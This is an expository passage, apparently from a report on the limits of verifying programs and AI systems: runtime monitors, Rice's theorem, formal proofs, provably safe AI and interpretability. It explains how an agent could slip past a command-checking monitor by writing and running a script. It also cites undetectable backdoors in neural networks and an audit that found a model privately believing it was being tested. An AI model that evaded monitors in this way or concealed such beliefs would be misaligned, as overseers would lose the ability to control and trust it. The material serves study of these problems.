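Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "The agent eventually asks for permission, and deletes nothing before then" requires that the agent delete nothing before asking (safety) and that it does ask (liveness). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P of executions can be split this way. An execution satisfies the safety part if P never becomes impossible, and the liveness part if P either holds or becomes impossible at some point. Any partial execution can be continued so that it satisfies the liveness part, because either some continuation satisfies P or P is already impossible. An execution that satisfies both parts satisfies P.

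### What a monitor can enforce

A verifier judges a program before it runs, whereas a *monitor* runs alongside the program, checks each step before the program takes it, and intervenes if the step would break a rule. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it must intervene at a definite point based on what has happened so far, without information about the future or about what the program would have done on other inputs.

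One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "nothing read", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send anything.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program would ever break this rule. The monitor can still enforce the rule on all of them because it only has to detect when the next step is forbidden. The program and monitor together then obey the rule, even if the program alone would have broken it.

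Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), connect this with the hierarchy. A check that runs before the program and always finishes with the right answer can enforce exactly the decidable properties. Monitors can enforce more properties, but none beyond Π₁. If a monitor can recognise every bad partial execution, an algorithm can search a program's partial executions and stop at the first bad one, much as `find_violation` does.

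A monitor cannot enforce even some Π₁ properties. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program may announce that it has finished with the resource, and must not use it afterwards. A monitor notices a violation only when the program uses the resource again, and by then another program may have it. To block the false announcement in time, the monitor would have to predict whether the program will use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem. Schneider's simpler example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing.

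A secrecy rule might require a program to behave exactly as it would if a certain file did not exist. A single execution cannot show a violation, because the rule compares two executions, and Hamlen and colleagues show that this property lies outside Π₁. The rule is still easy to enforce by changing the program before it runs, so that every directory listing it receives omits the file. This change stops the program from reacting to the file, and it does not affect a program that would have ignored the file anyway.

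In an agent loop, the natural place for a monitor is just before `run_tool`, where it can inspect each command. For the monitor to work, Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to tamper with it and that it recognise every way of performing the forbidden action. An agent with a command line could write a script that sends a message and then run the script, so a monitor that only checks for the usual "send" command would miss it. A monitor in the operating system is more likely to catch the message because it detects the network connection. Stopping the agent prevents harm from its next step, but neither monitor can make the agent finish its task.

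### The cost of refuting and confirming with finitely many inputs

For programs that always halt and have finitely many inputs, testing can both find violations and confirm their absence, but confirming absence can take many more tests. The two-byte program, for example, has 65,536 possible inputs. If 1% of them lead to B, random tests will find one after about 100 tries on average. If only one does, testing the inputs in random order takes about 32,800 tries on average. If none does, a tester who relies on outputs alone has to try all 65,536, because the last untested input could still lead to B.

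## No general verifier, yet proofs about particular programs

By Rice's theorem, every verifier for a non-trivial semantic property fails on some program, either by giving a wrong answer or by never giving one. Which program that is depends on the verifier, and there is no program on which every verifier fails.

### The order of the quantifiers

The two statements differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". In the same way, it is true that for every whole number there is a larger one, but false that there is a whole number larger than all the others.

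The second statement is false because, as with halting, one of the two constant answers is right for any single program. Constant verifiers are useless in practice, but the statement is still false if we consider only sound verifiers. If a program p never outputs B, a verifier that passes p and rejects every other program is sound and always stops. So a correct algorithm exists for any single program, but people may have no reason to believe its answer without a proof.

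The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable.

The program that defeats a given verifier contains that verifier. In the second proof of Rice's theorem, `opposite` includes the full text of `has_P`, so it can do the reverse of the verdict. The verifier's builders can repair this failure by running the old verifier on `opposite`, reversing the answer, and adding a line that gives the reversed answer for that one program. But the repaired verifier fails on the new version of `opposite` that contains it.

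If a and b are short, `opposite` is only slightly longer than the verifier it contains. Pérez-Acle proves a general result of this kind about rulebooks that list permitted programs and back each approval with machine-checkable evidence. Any such rulebook that is sound and n bits long omits some safe program of about n bits. Adding rules therefore lets a gatekeeper approve more programs, but never all the safe ones.

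CSER also writes that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That is true of `opposite`, but it is less reassuring about programs that are merely very hard to verify, since a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture takes only a few lines.

### Safe programs that a theory cannot prove safe

Every program is either safe or unsafe, but whether a safe program can be proved safe depends on which axioms the proof may use. Let T be a formal theory (a set of axioms with rules for deducing theorems from them) that can express statements about programs. Suppose that T's axioms are computable, meaning an algorithm can recognise them, and that T is sound, meaning everything it proves is true.

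An algorithm can list all of T's proofs by checking every text in order of length and keeping those in which each step follows the rules. Suppose T could prove every safe program safe. Then we could confirm that a program is safe by listing proofs until we found one of its safety. This would make "never outputs B" semi-decidable, but the Rice–Shapiro theorem implies that it is not. So some safe program has no proof of safety in T. T cannot prove that program unsafe either, because the statement would be false.

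This is a version of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. The programmer pron, in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, derives it from the halting problem in the same way. We can also write down a specific program that T cannot prove safe:

```
seeker(y):
    for each proof in T, from the shortest up:
        if it proves "seeker never outputs B":
            return B
```

If T proved `seeker` safe, `seeker` would find the proof and output B, so T would have proved something false. T is sound, so no such proof exists. `seeker` therefore searches forever and never outputs B, which makes it safe.

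We have just proved `seeker` safe even though T cannot. The proof used one assumption that T does not contain, namely that T is sound. A theory that includes this assumption can prove `seeker` safe, but it cannot prove the safety of the version of `seeker` built for that theory.

The order of the quantifiers also matters here. For every sound theory with computable axioms, there is a safe program that the theory cannot prove safe. But every safe program can be proved safe in some such theory, because adding "this program never outputs B" as an axiom to a sound theory gives another sound theory. That proof would convince nobody, since the new axiom is the claim in doubt.

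### Busy Beaver machines

The Busy Beaver function measures how hard it gets to decide whether programs halt as they grow. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states and two tape symbols takes when started on a blank tape.

No algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, it would decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape, because a machine still running after BB(n) steps will never halt. The same reasoning rules out any computable function that is always at least as large as BB(n). pron shows that it also applies to proofs. Each halting n-state machine has a shortest proof that it halts, and g(n) is the length of the longest of these proofs. No computable function is always at least as large as g(n), so a verifier cannot use a program's size to calculate when it is safe to stop looking for a proof.

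For a fixed n, however, BB(n) is just a number. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870 and checked the proof in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. There are about 17 trillion five-state machines. Participants wrote programs that recognised whole families of machines that run forever, and proved the last few cases one by one.

Anyone can now decide whether a five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps. An algorithm of this kind exists for every number of states n, but no single algorithm works for all n. The step limit for six-state machines, BB(6), is still unknown, and it is larger than a tower of exponents made of ten million 10s.

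### Machines beyond set theory

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the standard axioms of mathematics, called *ZFC*, cannot settle whether certain programs halt. Mathematicians can prove nearly all ordinary theorems in ZFC. Consider a program that lists everything ZFC proves and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever. But ZFC cannot prove this, since by Gödel's theorem a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

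Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a machine like this in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). It had 7,910 states and used a statement about graphs instead of searching directly for contradictions. Stefan O'Rear soon reduced this to 1,919 states, a size pron compares to a Python program of 100 to 200 lines. Later machines have fewer than 650 states.

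These machines also limit what ZFC can prove about the Busy Beaver function. If ZFC could prove the value of BB(1,919), it could also prove that O'Rear's machine is still running after that many steps and therefore never halts. ZFC cannot prove that the machine never halts if ZFC is consistent.

These examples show a limit of ZFC, so pron goes too far in concluding from them that mathematics can never determine what these programs do. Set theorists study stronger axioms that imply that ZFC is consistent, and with them it is easy to prove that O'Rear's machine runs forever. Anyone who doubts those axioms will doubt the proof, but few people doubt its conclusion.

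### The Riemann machine

Some programs looked as though they might be beyond proof but turned out not to be. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In 2002, Jeffrey Lagarias proved it equivalent to a statement that a simple program can test. For a whole number n, let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The hypothesis is true if and only if the divisors of n never add up to more than H + eᴴ ln H. The divisors of 12, for example, add up to 28, and the bound is about 28.32.

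A program can test a conjecture for one n after another and halt if it finds an exception. Yedidia and Aaronson built a Turing machine that halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false, and a later version needs only 744 states. For years nobody knew whether it halts. In November 2026 a proof found with AI proved the hypothesis, so the machine runs forever.

Suppose a program outputs the forbidden string B if it finds an exception to Lagarias's bound. A gatekeeper who demanded proof that it never outputs B would have had to reject it in October 2026 but can accept it now, although neither the program nor Rice's theorem has changed.

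### Accepting only programs that come with a proof

A gatekeeper can require whoever supplies a program to supply such a proof with it, instead of finding one itself. A proof is a finite text, and an algorithm can check each step, so checking always ends. The gatekeeper is sound but not complete, because it rejects safe programs that have no proof in its theory or whose suppliers have not found one.

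Type checkers, which many programming languages use, are a familiar example. They prevent operations on the wrong kind of data, such as adding a number to a word:

```
if long_search():
    total = 1 + "one"
```

If `long_search` never returns "true", this program never attempts the faulty addition. Most type checkers still reject it because they check the second line without working out whether the program will ever reach it. This keeps checking fast and ensures that it always finishes, and programmers can usually rewrite the code so that it passes.

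*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula described in a 1997 paper of the same name, applies the idea to programs from strangers. A computer about to run such a program (the host) proceeds as follows.

1. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that the code may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The host scans the code and computes a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
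3. The supplier sends a proof of this formula along with the code.
4. The host checks the proof and runs the code only if every step is valid.

The supplier must construct the proof. If the code contains loops, the supplier must also find a *loop invariant* for each one, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop, and no algorithm can always find one. The host does not need to trust the supplier. If someone tampers with the code in transit, the formula will usually change and the old proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy.

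Users can load small *eBPF* programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for instance to filter network traffic. A bad memory access there could crash the machine or let an attacker take it over, so before running a program, the kernel uses a verifier that tries to find a proof of memory safety itself. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values each variable can have. It rejects the program if it cannot establish that every memory access is within bounds. It also rejects a program if it reaches its limit of a million examined instructions before finishing, and until 2019 it rejected all loops. Programmers regularly have to rewrite safe code to get it accepted.

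The eBPF verifier is a complicated program and has had bugs. In 2020 a mistake in how it tracked 32-bit values let it accept programs that could read and write the kernel's memory. A proof checker can be much smaller, which makes such mistakes less likely.

Gatekeepers like these can work well without being complete. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can do its job if a checkable list contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. For example, a host might guarantee that it will accept every loop-free program that checks its memory bounds before each access. The host may accept or reject safe programs outside this group.

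### What seL4 and CompCert prove

People have proved much more than memory safety for some important programs, such as *seL4*, a small operating-system kernel. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows, where the specification describes what each system call should do. It follows that the kernel never crashes or writes past the end of a buffer, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct. Later proofs covered the compiled code and showed that the kernel can keep programs from reading or changing each other's data, but they did not show that it prevents every leak through timing.

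*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

*CompCert*, mainly the work of Xavier Leroy, is a C compiler with a proof that compiling introduces no errors, meaning that the compiled program does only what the source program allows. Errors already in the source program carry over to the compiled one. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

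In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested several compilers on randomly generated programs, and each compiled some of them wrongly. CompCert's errors were in parts that its proof did not cover at the time. The researchers found none in the verified part in about six years of processor time.

Neither achievement conflicts with Rice's theorem, because neither team had a general verifier. Each team wrote one program with its proof in mind and then spent years finding the proof.

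### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving properties of ordinary software was the effort required. The programming language Dafny leaves much of the work to automated provers, but programmers often still have to add loop invariants and other hints. In 2025, Dafny's developers presented a tool that uses a language model to suggest them.

In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would soon make such proofs cheap enough for mainstream use. He pointed out that a language model's tendency to make things up does little harm here, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

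By the autumn of 2026, the scale of such proofs had grown considerably. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Researchers at Anthropic and a company called Theorem began with existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a formal statement about all inputs, and Claude looked for a proof.

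EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of the 239 entry points, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could have covered them all. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, in a mathematical model of Linux and the RISC-V processor design. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, and Claude was unable to prove some targets.

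The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is around 900 times as much proof as for seL4, but the two are hard to compare. Claude's proofs are very verbose, at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, and they mostly establish only that programs don't crash, not that they do the right thing. In one case, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, conforms to the published standard. Along the way it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

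In the same month, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the proof covers the whole behaviour of a Linux process running the compiled program, and believes it is the first published proof of this kind. Human experts guided the AI models. Like the Anthropic team, Zellic and V12 worked with compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

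These projects dealt with code that was already written and deployed, unlike seL4, which was designed for verification. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a further test of this approach, in which two companies set out to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that establish encrypted WireGuard connections. The proof would have to cover both memory safety and agreement with the protocol.

All of these proofs are about conventional software. None shows that a trained neural network gives acceptable answers. Proving that would require a formal definition of an acceptable answer.

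### The specification gap

A proof establishes only its formal statement. Suppose we ask for a sorting program and specify that its output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. We also need to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but the specification for an operating system is a long document that may itself contain mistakes.

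The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by a developer of the testing library Hypothesis, describes several places where things can go wrong: the properties people want, the specification of what the system does, the implementation, and physical reality. A proof may connect two of these and leave a gap between the others.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such gaps in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs in three verified systems, and some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but, for the same reason, reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* gaining little confidence from hearing that somebody has formally verified a system.

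When AI writes the specification as well, someone still has to check it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had a model translate part of the company's code into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, agree that the bugs were real. But the proofs were about the model's own formal description of the code, so they did not show that the code was correct. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions.

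This matters most for the proposal to make AI itself provably safe. Its best-known advocates are Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that harm has to be made physically impossible, because trying to prevent it is not enough against a superintelligent adversary. In this plan, a human writes a specification, and a powerful AI produces a tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification. Nobody has to understand the tool or trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark mentions a proof checker written in only 350 lines of Python.

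If no AI can write the tool directly, Tegmark suggests training a neural network to do the task and then extracting what it has learned as ordinary code. Tegmark and Ziming Liu did this with a small network trained to add binary numbers. An automated method turned the network into a Python program, and they proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

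The example shows that the procedure can work, but addition has an exact specification and "causes no harm" does not. Proving that a laboratory machine will never make DNA that could harm people would require a definition of harm and a model of what each sequence does in a human body. Biologists have nothing close to such a model. In 2022 it was a considerable achievement for researchers at the University of Illinois to simulate 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. Similarly, a proof about a self-driving car's software cannot guarantee that the car will never crash, because it does not reliably account for ice on the road or what other drivers will do.

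Advocates of provable safety can reply that a model of the world can be conservative instead of exact. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The model can include uncertainty, and the guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm. But that limit is only as reliable as the model, and an adversary will look for whatever the model leaves out.

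For some dangers, a strict rule can replace a definition of harm. The DNA machine could accept only sequences from a list that biologists have judged harmless. Engineers could prove that its software obeys this rule, but the proof would not show that the biologists were right, and the machine would refuse many harmless sequences. A rule like this is much harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot, because the same answer about chemistry may help a student with homework or help someone else make a poison.

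## Behaviour and internal structure: what reading the weights can settle

Developers can observe a neural network's behaviour, and they can also study its weights to learn how it produces that behaviour. Some safety questions are about that process, so they concern structural properties, which Rice's theorem does not cover.

### Different networks, same function

Suppose a network takes one number x and has two neurons. The first neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network returns 3 times the first plus 5 times the second, so it gives 6 on input 2 and 10 on input −2. Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. The neurons in a layer of 1,000 can be reordered this way in more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways without changing any output.

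"The first neuron responds to positive inputs" is true of the original network and false of the swapped one, so it is a structural property. Researchers don't care about the order of neurons and would rather say "some neuron responds to exactly the positive inputs", which is true of both networks. This is also a structural property, because another network could compute the same function without any neuron for positive inputs, by adding 3x to 8 times the second neuron. Yet another could have an extra neuron that detects inputs above 100 but has an outgoing weight of 0, so it never affects the output.

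Safety questions can be sorted in the same way:

| Question about an AI system | Kind of property | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it ever give instructions for making a nerve agent? | Semantic | Only the outputs matter |
| Does its medical advice ever depend on the patient's name? | Semantic | The question compares outputs on different inputs |
| Does it always answer within 1,000 steps? | Structural | A slower program can give the same answers |
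| Does it represent a goal that it does not state? | Structural on most readings | Another system could give the same outputs without representing the goal |
| Did its developers train it on private medical records? | Neither | Identical weights can have different histories |

Whether having a goal is a semantic property depends on what "goal" means. If it means acting in ways that promote the goal in some situations, the property is semantic. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, usually mean something they could find in the network's *activations*, the numbers its neurons produce while it runs. A goal in this sense might not affect the output on any input. No behavioural test could then detect it, and it would do no harm unless further training connected it to the outputs.

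### Structural properties that no algorithm can decide

Structural properties can still be undecidable, as the printing problem showed. Another example is "halts on every input and has an even number of characters". This is structural because adding a space can change the answer without changing what the program does. But anyone who could decide it could also decide whether a program halts on every input, by adding a space if needed to make the length even.

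Fox calls properties of programs "traits" and divides each trait into two parts. A program is in the semantic part if every program that computes the same function also has the trait. All other programs with the trait are in the syntactic part. Fox's version of Rice's theorem covers non-trivial traits with no syntactic part. Fox also proves that a trait is undecidable if both parts are non-empty and the syntactic part is finite. For example, a gatekeeper might admit programs that never output B, plus five exempt programs that do. If an algorithm could apply this rule to every program, we could decide "never outputs B" by also checking whether the program is one of the five, which Rice's theorem rules out.

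Fox proves that traits with a time limit, by contrast, are always structural if any program has them, because adding useless steps to a program can make it miss the limit. On this basis, Fox objects to Alfonseca and colleagues' treatment of intelligence as a semantic property. Fox argues that a chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent, however good its answers were. Similarly, a moral self-driving bus may have less than a second to choose between going off a cliff and hitting a cyclist.

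Fox makes a different argument about containment. A program could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then output something harmless. Someone watching its memory could read the secret, even though the program would compute the same function as one that never wrote it. Fox concludes that the decidability of intelligence, morality and containment stays open until someone defines these terms more precisely.

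Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not settle the matter. But for many definitions a direct reduction from halting does. Let a be an intelligent program that answers well within the time limit, and consider this program:

```
E(y):
    simulate M on x for as many steps as y has symbols
    if M has halted by then:
        return nonsense
    else:
        return a(y)
```

E is only slightly slower than a. If M never halts on x, E gives the same answers as a. If M halts, E gives nonsensical answers to every sufficiently long question. A definition of intelligence is therefore undecidable, even with a time limit, if it requires sensible answers to questions of every length and allows for the small delay. A definition based on a fixed exam with a time limit is decidable, because an algorithm can run the exam.

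The same method works for containment. The program W from the section on Rice's theorem runs M on x and then outputs B. W can encode M's symbols so that B never appears on the tape during the simulation. W then writes B if and only if M halts on x, so whether a program ever writes B, even temporarily, is undecidable.

Fox suggests that the result about finite syntactic parts might one day be used to prove that intelligence is undecidable. However, the result cannot be used this way if intelligence has a time limit, as Fox conjectures. Every computable function can be computed by a program that exceeds the limit, so the semantic part of such a trait is empty.

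Andrea Asperti's *The Intensional Content of Rice's Theorem* (2008) extends the theorem to running time. Two programs are similar here if they compute the same function and their running times differ by at most a constant factor. Asperti proves that every non-trivial property that similar programs always share is undecidable. No algorithm can therefore decide whether a program's running time is at most proportional to the length of its input. The original proof of Rice's theorem contains most of the argument. The program N runs M on x before behaving like a. If M halts, this takes the same number of steps whatever N's input is, so N's running time differs from a's by at most a constant factor. The result does not cover the earlier example "halts on input 0 within 1,000 steps", because similar programs can differ on it.

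### What the code adds to running the program

Anyone who has a program's code can do everything a user can, because they can run it. Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas worked out what else the code provides in *On the Information Carried by Programs about the Objects They Compute* (2015). For programs that always halt, it provides an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. If an algorithm that reads the code can confirm a semantic property for every program that has it, then so can an algorithm that receives only such a limit and the program's outputs, one after another. Hoyrup's earlier example fits this result, because the algorithm used the program's number only to determine when to stop.

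Hoyrup and Rojas's result is about methods that work for every program computing a given function. It is consistent with the fact that anyone can read `return 0` and see that the program always returns 0, which no number of outputs could establish. Another program might return 1 if its input is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and 0 otherwise. If the conjecture is true, this program computes the same function, but reading it won't make that obvious. A useful verifier may accept one program and reject another that does the same thing, as type checkers do, and the code is very useful to such a verifier.

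Rice's theorem also doesn't address how much computation it takes to check a decidable property. *Circuits*, fixed arrangements of simple gates operating on bits, always finish and have finitely many possible inputs, so their semantic properties are all decidable. Researchers have therefore looked for a version of Rice's theorem in which "undecidable" becomes "hard to compute". The most obvious version is false, because "outputs 1 when every input bit is 0" is semantic and non-trivial but can be checked with one run.

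In *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Circuit Complexity Theory* (2000), Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan found a version of the theorem for a narrower group of properties, those that depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. They proved that an efficient algorithm for any non-trivial property of this kind would also give an efficient way to solve every problem in a class called UP, in which each yes answer has exactly one piece of easily checked evidence. Such an algorithm could, for instance, be used to factor large numbers efficiently. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) shows that it is also hard to compare reversible circuits, whose gates never lose information. One input is enough to show that two such circuits differ, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm in general that they agree on all inputs.

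Programmers sometimes try to hide how a program works by *obfuscating* it, which means rewriting it into an unreadable form that computes the same function. Ideally, the new code would reveal nothing that a user couldn't learn efficiently by running the program. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can do this for every program. Their proof uses a pair of programs like these:

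```
lock(y):
    if y == key: return secret
    else: return 0

test(p):
    run p on key for a limited time
    if the result is secret: return 1
    else: return 0
```

Suppose that `key` and `secret` are long random strings. Users who can only run the two programs have practically no chance of guessing either string, so they can't distinguish `lock` from a dummy that always returns 0. But anyone with the code of `lock`, however scrambled, can give it to `test`, which returns 1 for `lock` and 0 for the dummy. The two programs can be combined into one. (This doesn't contradict Hoyrup and Rojas, because a user with unlimited time could try every key.)

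The result shows that code sometimes reveals information that running the program doesn't, but it does not imply that a careful reader can always find what is hidden in a program. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a malicious trainer can give a simple type of neural network a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change its output by slightly altering the input. Under a cryptographic assumption, nobody can detect the backdoor efficiently, even with the weights and the training data. Trying every input would reveal it in principle, but would take far too long.

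### Does striking behaviour always have an explanation?

Perhaps networks that nobody has deliberately disguised are easier to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, turns this hope into a mathematical conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

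ARC's conjecture is about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits in which no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit mixed its bits like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

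According to the conjecture, there is an efficient verifier that receives a circuit and a short piece of advice about it, and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the verifier accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

In this report's terms, the verifier is complete but need not be sound. ARC describes a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly mixes the others. Such a circuit has the property with a probability of about 37%, so the verifier may have to accept this structure as a possible explanation even when the property is absent. Jacob Hilton of ARC points out that this makes the verifier's task much easier, because it only has to detect some non-random structure that could produce the property, such as unusual proportions of different gates.

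If a verifier also rejected every circuit without the property, it would follow that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. To see why, take any circuit c with n input bits and one output bit. We can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and flips all the bits of z unless c(x) = 1. This circuit has the striking property exactly when c never outputs 1. The verifier would therefore provide a short proof of every true claim that a circuit never outputs 1, and such proofs exist only if NP = coNP.

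Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Eric Neyman, also at ARC, reports that in experiments, the small circuits with the property had very obvious structure. This is only weak evidence, since small circuits have little room for complicated structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Refuting one of those versions would then refute the original.

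A trained network's low error is also striking, because a random network would do far worse. The Alignment Research Center hopes that such low error always has an explanation too, but its *Competing with sampling* allows for explanations as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use such an explanation to estimate how the network behaves.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how this could help with safety. Developers would record structure as it forms during training, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output, and train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. This could work even if no test had ever produced a catastrophe. ARC already has an algorithm that estimates the average output of certain networks from their weights more efficiently than by trying random inputs. But its accuracy is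 an average over networks with random weights, and the safety plan requires estimates for trained ones. Even a very good estimate would not prove that the model never misbehaves.

Winer calls such estimates "mechanistic" and says that ARC has no clear definition of the word. Roughly, the estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has seen. ARC had hoped to replace this informal rule with a mathematical test. Estimating an average from t random samples gives an expected squared error proportional to 1/t, so the errors for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to infinity. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always achieve a finite total, which would make it slightly better than sampling.

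Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. It does not refute the no-coincidence conjecture, or the weaker principle that some mechanistic estimator always does at least as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small setback for ARC's programme, but they now think it was a mistake to spend about a person-year on the idea, partly because AI was likely to be able to settle such a formal question soon.

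### From a mechanism to a guarantee

Rice's theorem does not prevent researchers from working out how a particular network works. Anyone with the weights can calculate what each neuron does on a given input. A single forward pass always ends, so the theorem is not the main obstacle to proving things about it.

Suppose researchers find that one group of neurons detects dangerous requests and another makes the model refuse whenever the first is active. To conclude that the model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent, they would have to show that the first group responds to every request for such instructions, including ones in code or in rare languages. They would also have to show that nothing else in the network can override the refusal. The first claim is about how part of the network responds to all relevant inputs, so it describes a semantic property of that part. Finding the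 mechanism replaces a question about the whole network with questions about smaller parts. These may be much easier to answer, but tests on examples can't fully answer them either. Researchers have constructed formal proofs of accuracy for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares these proofs with the center's less formal explanations.

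Researchers can also be wrong about the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions because it had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The paper notes that several popular interpretability methods similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing each explanation against definite alternatives.

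In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable, even in very large models. Many researchers had concluded from an early image-recognition network that neurons mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata found that after ordinary improvements to that network's design, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. But the remaining neurons, or some unexpected interaction, could still produce a bad output on a rare input.

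Other methods translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Reading outputs alone could miss this kind of structural finding. However, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true, and the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

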